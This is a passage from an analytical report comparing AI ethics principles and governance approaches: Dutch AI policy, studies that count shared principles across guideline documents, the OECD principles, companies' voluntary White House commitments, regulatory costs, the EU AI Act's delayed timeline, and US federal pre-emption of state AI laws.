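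In October 2019 the Dutch government adopted a national strategy, the *Strategic Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence*. It had three tracks: using AI's social and economic opportunities; creating the right conditions through research, training and data; and protecting rights, safety and open markets. On the same day the interior minister sent parliament a separate letter on AI, public values and human rights (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2019). The researchers got their national plan, though perhaps not because of the manifesto. The government named AINED's report and a white paper from an AI task force as important building blocks, and the European Commission had asked every member state for a plan.

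The demand for an alliance was the one most clearly met. According to Taskforce AI's *Algoritmen die werken voor iedereen*, employers, the economics ministry, TNO, the universities' association and the digital industry team initiated the Netherlands AI Coalition. In October 2019 the coalition published an action agenda to complement the government's plan (NL AI Coalitie, 2019). Business had a strong voice from the start. The task force included Philips, IBM and the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize, and the Dutch government wrote that companies would determine whether the country led or followed.

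The manifesto most clearly influenced the research agenda that NWO published on 1 November 2019. In the agenda, Van den Bosch and colleagues called the manifesto "a useful starting point" and referred readers to it for many of the computer science problems. Hindriks was one of the agenda's editors and Bosse sat on its expert committee. Explainability, responsibility and social awareness became themes throughout the agenda, which also covered law, ethics and AI's place in society.

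More money followed, but less than the researchers and companies wanted. According to the Rathenau Institute, AI projects' share of NWO's available funding rose from 1.5 percent in 2016 to 12.3 percent in 2019. The manifesto can't explain all of that growth, since it appeared only in September 2018. In April 2021 the National Growth Fund awarded €276 million, a large sum for Dutch AI, for the first phase of a programme meant to lead to about €2.1 billion of investment by 2027. The award was about 13 percent of that total.

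Progress on infrastructure was also partial. The European Commission's *Netherlands AI Strategy Report* mentions measures to promote data sharing and investment in supercomputers. In 2025 the state planned to reserve nearly €70 million for an "AI factory" in Groningen, according to a document from the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate. The EU approved its share of the funding that October, and in December the Ministerie van Economische Zaken (2025) was still arranging the national subsidy. The factory should give researchers more computing power, but the manifesto's main request was for data.

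Teaching is the hardest demand to judge. The government's 2019 plan included better training and more AI talent as an objective, but that didn't by itself create places for the students universities were turning away. Keeping specialists in the country evidently remained difficult. In November 2025 more than 50 experts warned that highly trained people were increasingly tempted to leave, according to DutchNews' *Experts call for billion-euro AI plan to keep NL competitive*.

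Those experts called for an "AI Delta Plan", named after the country's flood defences, according to NL Times' *Dutch experts call for ambitious plan to dominate global artificial intelligence race* (2025). They wanted several billion euros of investment every year and two new national institutes, one to fund high-risk research. They also went beyond the 2018 manifesto by asking for temporary exemptions from existing rules and for changes that would let startups dismiss highly paid staff more easily.

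Their main argument, as in 2018, was that the Netherlands had strong foundations but no coordinated national effort, and was falling behind the United States and China. This may mean that the government did too little in between. But researchers could repeat the argument however much the government spent, because the leading countries keep investing too. A later government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, listed the Delta Plan among its sources on AI infrastructure, though this does not commit the government to paying for it.

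## Where the documents agree and how far the agreement goes

The table below compares five of the texts on eleven subjects. "Silent" means that the authors made no specific recommendation, not that they opposed one. The first column covers only ITI's 2017 principles. The second covers only the ten recommendations in the report by Campolo and colleagues.

| Subject | ITI principles | AI Now 2017 | UNI principles | Toronto Declaration | Dutch manifesto |
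|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New law | Caution before new laws or taxes | More policy on AI at work, no general AI law | Global convention, ban on autonomous weapons | Binding laws against discrimination by companies | Silent |
| Outside inspection | Silent | Public auditing of agencies' systems, published company tests | Decision logs for investigators | Independent audits where risks are significant | Research on verification, no duty to allow it |
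| Source code | Governments shouldn't demand it | Silent | Neither necessary nor sufficient for transparency | Silent | Silent |
| Bias | Reduce it together with others | Test before release, monitor afterwards | Developers should look for it and keep it from spreading | Duty to prevent discrimination, intended or not | A problem for research |
| Government use | Silent | No black-box systems in high-stakes domains | Silent | Check systems for discrimination, tell the public about them | Silent |
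| Liability | Help to "inform" a framework | Silent | People and companies, never robots | Remedies and sanctions | Silent |
| Work | Training for job changes | Study hiring, management and monitoring | Consultation, explanations, appeals, a just transition | Silent | Silent |
| Data | Representative data | Records of origin and use | Workers' control over the data AI systems generate | Check for incomplete or biased data | Open important datasets to research |
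| Research money | Public money for long-term, high-risk research | More research, no request for money | Silent | Silent | Substantial investment, no sum given |
| Education | Science, engineering and the humanities | Silent | Retraining by employers | Training for officials | More teaching capacity, courses for employees |
| Enforcement | Silent | Oversight of ethical codes, no body named | Collective agreements, global bodies | Complaints, courts, independent oversight | Silent |

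Bias and data are the only subjects on which all five groups recommended something, and their recommendations on data differed. UNI wanted employees to control the data collected about their work, the Dutch researchers wanted their country to open its most important datasets to research, and ITI and AI Now were mainly concerned with the quality of data. A warehouse company that records how fast each employee works could satisfy ITI and AI Now with representative, well-documented records even if employees never saw them, but this would not satisfy UNI.

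The table shows few direct contradictions. The clearest is on new law, where ITI urged caution and the human rights groups wanted binding rules for companies. ITI also objected to governments demanding source code. None of the other four groups asked for that, though the Montreal Declaration did. Most of the remaining differences are about priorities. For example, a government could fund the research the Dutch group wanted and also require the audits in the Toronto Declaration.

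The groups often left out proposals that wouldn't have served their interests. ITI didn't propose outside inspection or enforcement, which would have burdened its members. UNI and the human rights groups didn't ask for research money, most of which would have gone to other people. But AI Now left out liability, though it had no obvious reason to avoid the subject.

### Counting the principles

By early 2018 the lawyer Jessica Fjeld felt she was hearing about a new set of AI principles "every other day", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020). She noticed that the same words kept coming up, but asked "how similar was it really?" She and other researchers tried to answer this with content coding, in which readers mark which topics on a fixed list each document contains, so that they can count and compare the documents.

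Fjeld and her colleagues at the center, part of Harvard University, published *Principled Artificial Intelligence* in January 2020. They compared 36 prominent documents from governments, companies, civil society and other bodies, and sorted 47 principles into eight broad themes. They kept the sample small partly so readers could compare documents side by side in a chart.

In a larger study, *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) of ETH Zurich analysed 84 documents, including all five in the table above. They identified eleven principles and counted how many documents mentioned each one.

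Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues collected the largest of these samples for *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2024), with 200 documents from 37 countries. They started from two public inventories, removed duplicates and searched the web for more. They found at least 17 recurring principles. They also summarised earlier counts, including the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff's review of about twenty documents that he considered internationally relevant.

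The counts agree on the most common principles but not on how common they are:

| Share of documents that mention the principle | Fjeld (36 documents) | Jobin (84 documents) | Hagendorff (about 20 documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness or justice | 100% | 81% | 77% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 97% | 71% | 77% |
| Privacy | 97% | 56% | 77% |
| Transparency | 94% | 87% | 68% |

The figures for privacy differ most, from just over half of the documents to nearly all of them. This is partly because the researchers chose different documents and partly because they defined their categories differently. Jobin and colleagues counted consent under "freedom and autonomy", so a company that promised only to ask people's consent before using their records would not have been counted as mentioning privacy. Fjeld and colleagues used broader themes, which are easier to match, so the near-unanimity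 in their figures is partly a result of how they grouped the principles.

Agreement was weaker on points that would limit what a company or agency may do. Fjeld and her colleagues found human control of technology in 69 percent of the 36 documents they reviewed, and a recommendation for new regulation in 53 percent. In the Zurich study, no principle appeared in all 84 documents. Only 14 mentioned sustainability, and only 6 mentioned solidarity, a category that included social security and social cohesion. UNI's demand that governments support people who lose their jobs to AI, one of the unions' main concerns, would fit best under solidarity.

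### How companies' texts differed

Most of these researchers were looking for consensus, but Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, also looked for differences. From 224 candidates, they kept 112 documents published by organisations in 25 countries between January 2016 and July 2019. They included only documents available in English and left out those that covered technology ethics in general or a single use of AI, such as self-driving cars.

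They then scored each document on 25 ethics topics. A topic got 0 if it was absent, 1 if the document mentioned it in passing and 2 if the document discussed it properly. They also scored how many people took part in writing each document and how closely it engaged with law and regulation. Two researchers scored each document separately, then met to settle their differences.

Documents from companies covered fewer topics than those from governments and non-governmental organisations, engaged less with law and were drafted less openly. Companies tended to emphasise problems that seem to have a technical solution, such as bias and transparency. Non-governmental organisations covered a wider range, including accountability and misinformation, while governments concentrated on unemployment and economic growth. ITI's principles fit the company pattern fairly well, since ITI proposed representative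 data as a remedy for bias but left liability to later discussion.

Some of the gap between sectors may come from the method. To be fair to short documents, Schiff and colleagues accepted a single clear sentence as a proper discussion of a topic if the whole text was only a page long. But a one-page code still has little room for 25 topics, so companies would score lower on breadth if they wrote shorter texts. The researchers also judged participation only from each document's account of its own drafting, so a company that consulted widely but didn't mention it would count as closed. These weaknesses probably don't explain why companies chose the topics they did.

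The Zurich researchers found a similar division on how to achieve transparency. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main proponents of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. Software that highlights the part of a scan behind a diagnosis, for example, can be very useful to a doctor. But the company decides what the software explains, whereas an outside auditor can ask questions the company would prefer to avoid.

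### The same word for different requests

Two documents that mention the same subject may recommend opposite things. The clearest example is Fjeld's category "recommends adoption of new regulations". She and her colleagues discussed ITI under that heading, even though ITI had asked governments to be cautious before adopting new laws. The 53 percent figure alone doesn't show whether ITI was counted.

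Removing one document would lower that figure only from 19 of 36 to 18, or exactly half. The larger uncertainty is about the other documents, because some authors may have wanted a strict law with penalties and others only a light update of existing rules. That difference matters far more to a legislator deciding whether to act than whether the true figure is 50 or 53 percent.

Privacy is another example, depending on how one reads the texts. According to Corrêa and colleagues, a Chinese government-backed white paper of 2018 accepted that AI might gather information beyond what people had consented to. India's discussion paper on a national strategy called for much greater public awareness of data collection, so that consent would be meaningful. Both texts deal with privacy, but a company that followed the Chinese approach would violate the Indian one.

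The Zurich study's category of "justice and fairness" was especially wide, covering diversity, access to technology, the absence of bias, and remedies for people who have suffered harm. ITI's principles have a heading on "democratising access and creating equality of opportunity", according to *Ethical And Legal Aspects Of Development And Implementation Of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The Toronto Declaration called for compensation and sanctions. Either kind of provision could place a document in the category, but someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program would get a training course under ITI's principles and a legal claim under the Toronto Declaration.

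The same problem affects "responsibility", a category in which the Zurich researchers included liability. Both ITI and UNI mention liability, but ITI offered to help governments think about it, while UNI insisted that people and companies must always remain liable. Unlike ITI's commitment, UNI's principle at least identifies the possible defendants if an autonomous forklift injures a worker.

Human rights are a more surprising case. In Fjeld's sample, seven of the eight company documents (88 percent) referred to human rights, compared with 80 percent of civil society documents and 46 percent of government documents. The exact ranking means little with so few company documents, but companies were clearly willing to use the language of human rights. Mentioning those rights commits a company to much less than accepting an independent audit, which the Toronto Declaration called for.

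People who cite the study by Jobin and colleagues only as proof of a global consensus leave out the disagreement it found. The researchers reported agreement around five principles, but also "substantive divergence" on what those principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to put them into practice. For example, authors who wanted more disclosure disagreed on what to disclose, with suggestions ranging from source code to the possible effects of a system.

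### What the counts left out

Fjeld's counts leave out some of the sharpest disagreements. The selection rules excluded AI Now's 2018 report, which asked governments to let existing regulators audit AI in their own fields. They also excluded texts that only called for funding or new agencies. This was reasonable for a study of principles, because such texts may contain no principles to compare. But the excluded texts deal with decisions governments have to make about how much to spend, which agency to put in charge and what powers to give it.

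The Zurich researchers included the Dutch manifesto and three AI Now reports. However, none of their eleven principles covers research funding or university places, which were central to what the Dutch group wanted. Only the manifesto's remarks on subjects such as explanation, responsibility and bias fit the principles. Judged by those remarks alone, the manifesto would look much more like the Toronto Declaration than it is.

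Schiff and colleagues' broad categories also obscure some differences. They sorted organisations into public, private and non-governmental because finer categories, such as trade unions, were less reliable to code. The non-governmental category therefore combines unions with universities and advocacy groups, and an average across it would hide how little UNI and the Dutch researchers have in common in the table above. It is also unclear where a trade association such as ITI belongs, since it isn't a for-profit corporation but represents many of them.

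They had also considered recording whether each organisation proposed a way to monitor compliance, and whether the monitors would be internal or external. They dropped some such measures because the information was largely missing or too hard to code reliably, which they called "arguably a finding in itself". It probably is, since a member of the public has little chance of finding out who would check a promise if trained readers can't tell.

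Another difficulty is that each document counts once, whoever wrote it. The result describes the organisations that publish principles, which most people in the world don't belong to. In the Zurich sample, private companies produced 19 documents and trade union federations produced one, UNI's. IBM, Microsoft and Intel each appear twice, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has two versions of the same text. The United States and the United Kingdom together account for 40 percent of the documents, and no African or South American country issued one of its own.

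Adding more documents solves only part of the problem. Corrêa and colleagues criticised earlier studies for their small samples and covered more countries. They still found that the documents came mostly from countries that develop AI, and that most were "superficial and generic" about practical application. A larger collection of vague texts shows more reliably which phrases are popular, but it is no better evidence of what their authors would accept in a law.

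The companies also had a reason to use popular phrases. When ITI released its principles, Axios' *Tech companies pledge to use artificial intelligence responsibly* reported that the companies hoped to win over critics in Washington and help stave off regulation. An organisation with that aim will naturally promise fairness and transparency, because its critics want them. These promises are therefore weak evidence that a company would support a law to enforce them.

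### The OECD principles as a test

There is still a good case for a shared vocabulary, because it helps the parties to a dispute identify what they disagree about, even if it doesn't settle the dispute. In 2017, ITI and AI Now didn't even mean the same thing by "AI", and governments trying to negotiate common rules would have had the same problem.

The best test of this argument is the set of AI principles that 42 countries adopted in May 2019 through the OECD. An expert group of more than 50 people had helped to prepare them, with members from governments, business, trade unions, civil society and universities. The five principles call for:

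- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Four of these closely match four of the five most common principles in the Zurich count, and the fifth, privacy, comes under human-centred values. Many of the same kinds of organisations that produced the earlier documents took part in the OECD's work, and they had already been using these words for two or three years, which probably made it easier to reach agreement. The OECD might still have arrived at a similar list without the earlier documents, since most of these ideas are older than the debate on AI.

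The OECD's recommendations gave most of the groups in this debate something they had asked for. Researchers got a recommendation that governments invest in research and open datasets. Unions got a call for a fair transition and a reference to internationally recognised labour rights. Human rights groups got a provision that people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the result, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. ITI got a recommendation for international technical standards developed by consensus.

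On the most disputed subjects, however, either side could read the OECD principles in its favor. The principles say governments should "review and adapt, as appropriate" their policy and regulatory frameworks. ITI could read this as support for its request to look at existing tools first, while the human rights groups could read it as a reason to pass new laws. On source code, the OECD came closer to ITI, explaining that transparency doesn't generally require companies to disclose it. The principles don't specify who should audit a system or what happens to a company that ignores the principles.

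Even so, the agreement had effects. In June 2019 the G20 leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's, which extended them to non-member countries including China, India and Russia. A year later the Council of Europe published a survey of existing AI guidelines by Ienca and Vayena (2020), who had also co-written the Zurich study, for a committee examining whether to write a treaty. They warned the committee that people who agreed AI should be "ethical" still disagreed about what that meant.

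The strongest evidence of influence is the OECD's definition of an AI system, which spread from a non-binding text into binding law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law used its own definition, tied to a list of programming techniques. European lawmakers later replaced it with one very close to the OECD's, and the Council of Europe used nearly the same words in its treaty. The OECD had meanwhile revised its definition in November 2023 to include systems that generate "content", the word missing from ITI's suggested wording.

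However, a definition helps a court decide whether a law applies to a particular system, while a principle such as "fairness" leaves the court to choose between competing measures. The OECD case is good evidence that common terms make laws easier to coordinate, but much weaker evidence that governments agree on what those laws should require. France and the United States both adopted the OECD principles in 2019. By the end of 2024, France was subject to the EU's AI Act, while the US Congress had passed no comparable law. Both governments could still reasonably say their policies were consistent with the principles.

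## Whether voluntary commitments are enough or new law is needed

The main dispute of 2017 and 2018 was whether companies should have to follow AI principles. ITI wanted governments to rely first on existing law and companies' own commitments, and to legislate only where those left a real gap. Campolo and colleagues didn't propose a general AI law either, but they wanted ethical codes to come with outside oversight and accountability. The human rights groups wanted duties that people could enforce in court. Governments as different as those of France and the United States could endorse the OECD principles because these leave open whether companies have to follow them.

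None of the groups wanted to abolish voluntary codes. They disagreed mainly about what to do while it is unclear whether such codes work. Who was right depends largely on whether companies keep unenforced promises and on how much a law costs. There was little evidence on either question in 2017, and there is somewhat more now.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, revised its code of ethics in 2018 for the first time since 1992. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading the code affects what developers decide. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years of experience. They imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer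 and decided what to do in 11 ethical dilemmas, most of them taken from questions on a programmers' forum. In one, a developer could either copy data to a personal hard drive to work on it at home or stay late at the office.

The researchers picked about half of the participants at random to read a summary of the ACM code, with the option of opening the full text. They told the rest only that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, said in a 2018 NC State announcement that keeping a code up to date was still admirable, but that the profession now had to find out what does promote ethical behaviour.

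This is weaker evidence against codes than it first appears. The comparison group had also been told that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general appeal. The experiment was also small, with about 50 professionals in each group. In the dilemma about collecting user data, 59 percent of those who had seen the code chose the second of the two options, compared with 46 percent of the others. That gap could easily be chance, but the experiment was probably also too small to detect a real effect of that size. McNamara and colleagues cited six studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

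One of the dilemmas put to the students resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected official tests and reduced a car's pollution only while they ran. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal would have written such software, while the other students were more willing to. Perhaps a memorable case with real penalties influences developers more than a list of principles, though students who follow the news may also differ in other ways. The scandal also complicates the case for regulation, because Volkswagen was evading binding rules and mandatory tests.

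The ACM code is for individual developers, whereas ITI's principles were for companies, which set budgets and release dates. A developer who takes a code seriously may still have a manager who doesn't. Evidence about companies' promises is therefore more relevant to ITI's position.

### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included having people inside and outside the company test models for dangerous behaviour, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models can and can't do. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, a sequence close to the one ITI had recommended in 2017.

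Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

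The companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Microsoft 73, while Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The average varied even more from one commitment to another:

| Commitment | Average score | What affects the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and audio | 92% | Half of the companies made no such models but mostly received the points anyway |
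| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero, some of which develop few models themselves |

Wang and colleagues also print an average of 22.9 percent for protecting weights, but only the lower figure fits their scores for individual companies.

All 16 companies reported on their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Companies evidently did more to document the promises that suited their business than the ones that gave outsiders access. Schiff and colleagues had found something similar in companies' ethics documents, which concentrated on problems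 with technical solutions.

But a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft in detail. Some commitments were also too vague to test. For example, the companies promised to work on "protecting children", and Meta got the point for working with child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms can prevent anyone from detecting abuse material.

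The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything. The researchers had no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of similar companies that hadn't signed, so OpenAI might have scored 83 percent without promising anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies, but they may have had more staff and a business closer to what the commitments described.

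So ITI may still be right that commitments can work. But Wang and colleagues also found that nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, so two years later outsiders still couldn't tell which ones the companies had kept. This is better evidence for AI Now's tenth recommendation, that ethical codes need oversight, than for any particular law. An agreement could have required each company to publish a report after six months, as the researchers suggested, without new legislation.

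One advantage of voluntary commitments is that they can outlast a change of president. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which had imposed some requirements, but the companies' commitments survived. This advantage matters less if nobody checks whether the companies follow them.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics attributed weak promises to "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to look responsible and keep regulation away. The legal scholar Ben Wagner described ethics as an "escape from regulation" in a 2018 essay. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, accused the group of ethics washing in April 2019. He counted only four ethicists among its 52 members and objected that its final guidelines no longer contained "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow.

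There is fairly good evidence that ITI's members had regulation in mind. Axios reported at the time that they hoped to stave it off. According to MacRumors' *Industry Group Representing Apple and Google Releases AI Policy Principles*, ITI's president, Dean Garfield, said the industry had learned "painful lessons" from staying out of earlier debates and that its ability to innovate depended on how society perceived it. But his explanation also fits a more innocent motive, since companies need customers to trust their products and behaving well is one way to earn that trust.

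It is much harder to show that principles delayed any law. In Europe, vague principles may have helped bring about binding rules by giving lawmakers a starting point. The Commission proposed its AI Act two years after the guidelines that Metzinger criticised, and EU lawmakers cited those guidelines in the Act's preamble.

The charge fits the United States better, since Congress has passed no comparable law. But Congress hasn't passed a general privacy law after decades of debate, so it might have been just as slow without any AI principles. State legislatures acted even though the principles existed. The critics were probably right about some companies' motives, but they haven't shown that the tactic worked.

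Motives also matter less once there is a bill to debate, because a company may oppose a badly drafted law or accept a good one whether or not it was sincere about its principles. ITI's requests when governments started to legislate are better evidence of its position than its 2017 promises.

### What law costs

ITI warned that regulation could keep products off the market, especially those of startups. The best evidence on this comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital investment in European and American technology companies before and after that date. They found that European companies got fewer deals and less money afterward, relative to American ones.

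*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), a study of Google's app store by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, found a larger effect. Using data on 4.1 million apps from 2016 to 2019, it concluded that the regulation drove about a third of existing apps out of the store and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. It estimated that this would eventually reduce the benefit users got from apps by about a third.

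These losses are serious, but neither study measured the regulation's benefits. If an app closes because its owner made money by selling users' locations, its users lose the app but gain some privacy, and Janssen and colleagues did not estimate the value of that privacy. The investment study covers only the short run, when companies and investors were still working out what the rules meant. Most apps are on sale in many countries at once, so the app study also has no obvious comparison group of similar apps unaffected by the regulation.

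The results also don't carry over directly to an AI law. The data protection regulation applies to almost any business that holds personal data, including a small shop with a mailing list. The AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, so they should affect fewer companies but cost each one more.

Estimates of the AI Act's costs are mostly forecasts. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reported a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in additional costs for certain high-risk systems. An earlier study for the Commission, from 2021, put the cost at about €29,300 a year for a system that cost €170,000 to develop, or roughly 17 percent of the development cost. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), a South Korean news report, gave the same annual figure, although both the Act and the technology had changed considerably since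 2021.

The 17 percent estimate was for a company that did none of the required work already. A bank that already tests and documents its credit model would pay much less. The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that had defended black-box systems, nevertheless used the study to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Some of the study's researchers replied that the think tank had misread their figures, which were maximums and applied only to high-risk systems.

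In March 2026, DIGITALEUROPE and its partners told lawmakers in their *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) that compliance might cost around €500 billion a year. That estimate covers regulation across the whole EU economy, so it is almost no help in judging whether the AI Act is worth its cost.

Costs per system weigh more on small companies, as ITI argued. A charge of €30,000 a year might bankrupt a startup with one product and a few customers. But for a hiring program that assesses 10,000 applicants a year, the same charge comes to €3 per applicant. Whether that is worth paying depends on how many wrongful rejections the checks would prevent, and nobody seems to have a good estimate. Measuring this will take time because the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

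### The European law and its delay

The AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024, follows the risk-based approach. It bans a few practices, sets detailed duties for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or welfare decisions, requires some others to disclose their use of AI, and leaves the rest alone. Mills notes that fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

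In mid-2026 the EU's lawmakers amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. After these changes, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, the main dates are:

- 2 February 2025: the original bans apply.
- 2 August 2025: rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, apply.
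- 2 August 2026: most other rules apply and enforcement begins.
- 2 December 2026: additional bans apply.
- 2 December 2027: rules for separate high-risk systems, such as hiring programs, apply.
- 2 August 2028: rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, apply.

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. Because of the delay, someone rejected by a hiring program in December 2026 still cannot rely on the Act's duties for high-risk systems, more than five years after the Commission proposed them. The data protection regulation and ordinary discrimination law do apply.

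A lack of technical standards was one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume that its system meets the corresponding legal duty. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for such standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

This partly supports ITI's 2019 warning to NIST against setting AI standards too early in the technology's development. Lawmakers had required high-risk systems to be accurate and robust before anyone had agreed how to show it. But this also shows a risk in letting industry lead the writing of standards, as ITI favoured. Companies that help write the standards can gain from finishing late if the law waits for them. There is no evidence that they slowed the work deliberately, and a legal deadline with a simple fallback test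 would remove the incentive to delay.

ITI hasn't asked the EU to repeal the Act. In April 2026, ITI and 14 other associations signed BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They supported fixed dates for the high-risk rules, fewer overlaps with existing product law, and a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. But they wanted companies to be able to keep systems out of the EU's public database if the companies concluded the systems weren't high-risk.

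The associations asked for an extra 12 months before companies had to label AI-generated content, for both new and existing systems. But the amended Act gives certain providers an extra four months, and only for systems already on the market by August 2026.

Other critics thought the changes were too small. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) wanted lawmakers to agree on the delay quickly and then review the Act's structure, because makers of machinery and medical devices were already struggling with overlapping requirements. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thought the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were too demanding and that the EU had only given itself more time.

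Amnesty International and European Digital Rights, a network of advocacy groups, opposed the Commission's proposals in November 2025 as a retreat from protections that people had already won. Their objection is strongest against the delay, because the people these systems score must wait longer for protection. It is weaker against the law as a whole, because the amendments also extended the Act's restrictions to non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

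### Who may regulate AI in the United States

American states have passed their own AI laws while there is no federal one. Colorado adopted a broad law on high-risk systems in 2024. In 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) set basic transparency and safety requirements for the largest AI companies. Matsui (2025), a member of Congress from California, wrote that leading AI companies agreed with this approach.

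Much of the industry would prefer a single national law. In December 2025 ITI's president, Jason Oxman, asked President Trump and Congress for a national framework that would override, or pre-empt, state AI laws, according to MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'* (2025). Oxman argued that businesses of every size should be able to use AI responsibly without working through fifty sets of rules. ITI had made the same argument for a national privacy law in 2018.

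ITI had thus gone from urging caution about new laws in 2017 to asking for one. The size of this concession depends on what the law would contain. A strict national law would protect people in states that have not acted, but a weak one would remove the state laws and leave little in their place except the companies' own commitments.

The day after Oxman's statement, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge such laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026, the White House released a framework for Congress that proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" but did not itself change the law, according to Morgan Lewis' *White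 House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026).

The privacy group EPIC has opposed each of these steps. Its president, Alan Butler, argued that a U.S. president has no authority to eliminate state laws. His argument is well supported, because overriding a state law generally requires the Constitution or an act of Congress, not an executive order. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that existing federal rules override conflicting state AI laws. EPIC replied that the FTC also lacked the authority to eliminate state laws.

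Opponents who lack the authority to change a state law can still pressure the state into changing it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new version relies mainly on notifying people, and EPIC complained that it drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change, since Colorado's legislature had already postponed the original law in 2025.

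Congress has struggled to agree on whether federal law should pre-empt state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, Greenberg Traurig (2025) reported. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, it would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

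A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. It would require developers of the most advanced models to manage serious risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would bar states from adding their own duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. States could still regulate employers that use hiring software, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy.

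In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor, so that any state law with stronger protections would stand. This would meet much of EPIC's objection, but it would leave companies with the fifty sets of rules that Oxman wanted to avoid. Someone would also have to decide which laws count as stronger, which is hard when a state requires faster incident reports but fewer audits than the federal rules do.

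ITI's senior vice president, Mike Flynn, put more weight on the risk of overregulation than on the states when he testified to a Senate committee in June. He warned that broad rules for one part of the industry, such as AI models, would affect others, including cloud services and chips (Flynn, 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). But he also asked Congress to increase funding for the government body that assesses the capabilities of the most advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and to write it into law. ITI therefore supports a permanent public role in testing, which it had not requested in 2017, though Flynn didn't ask for the center to have the power to stop a release.

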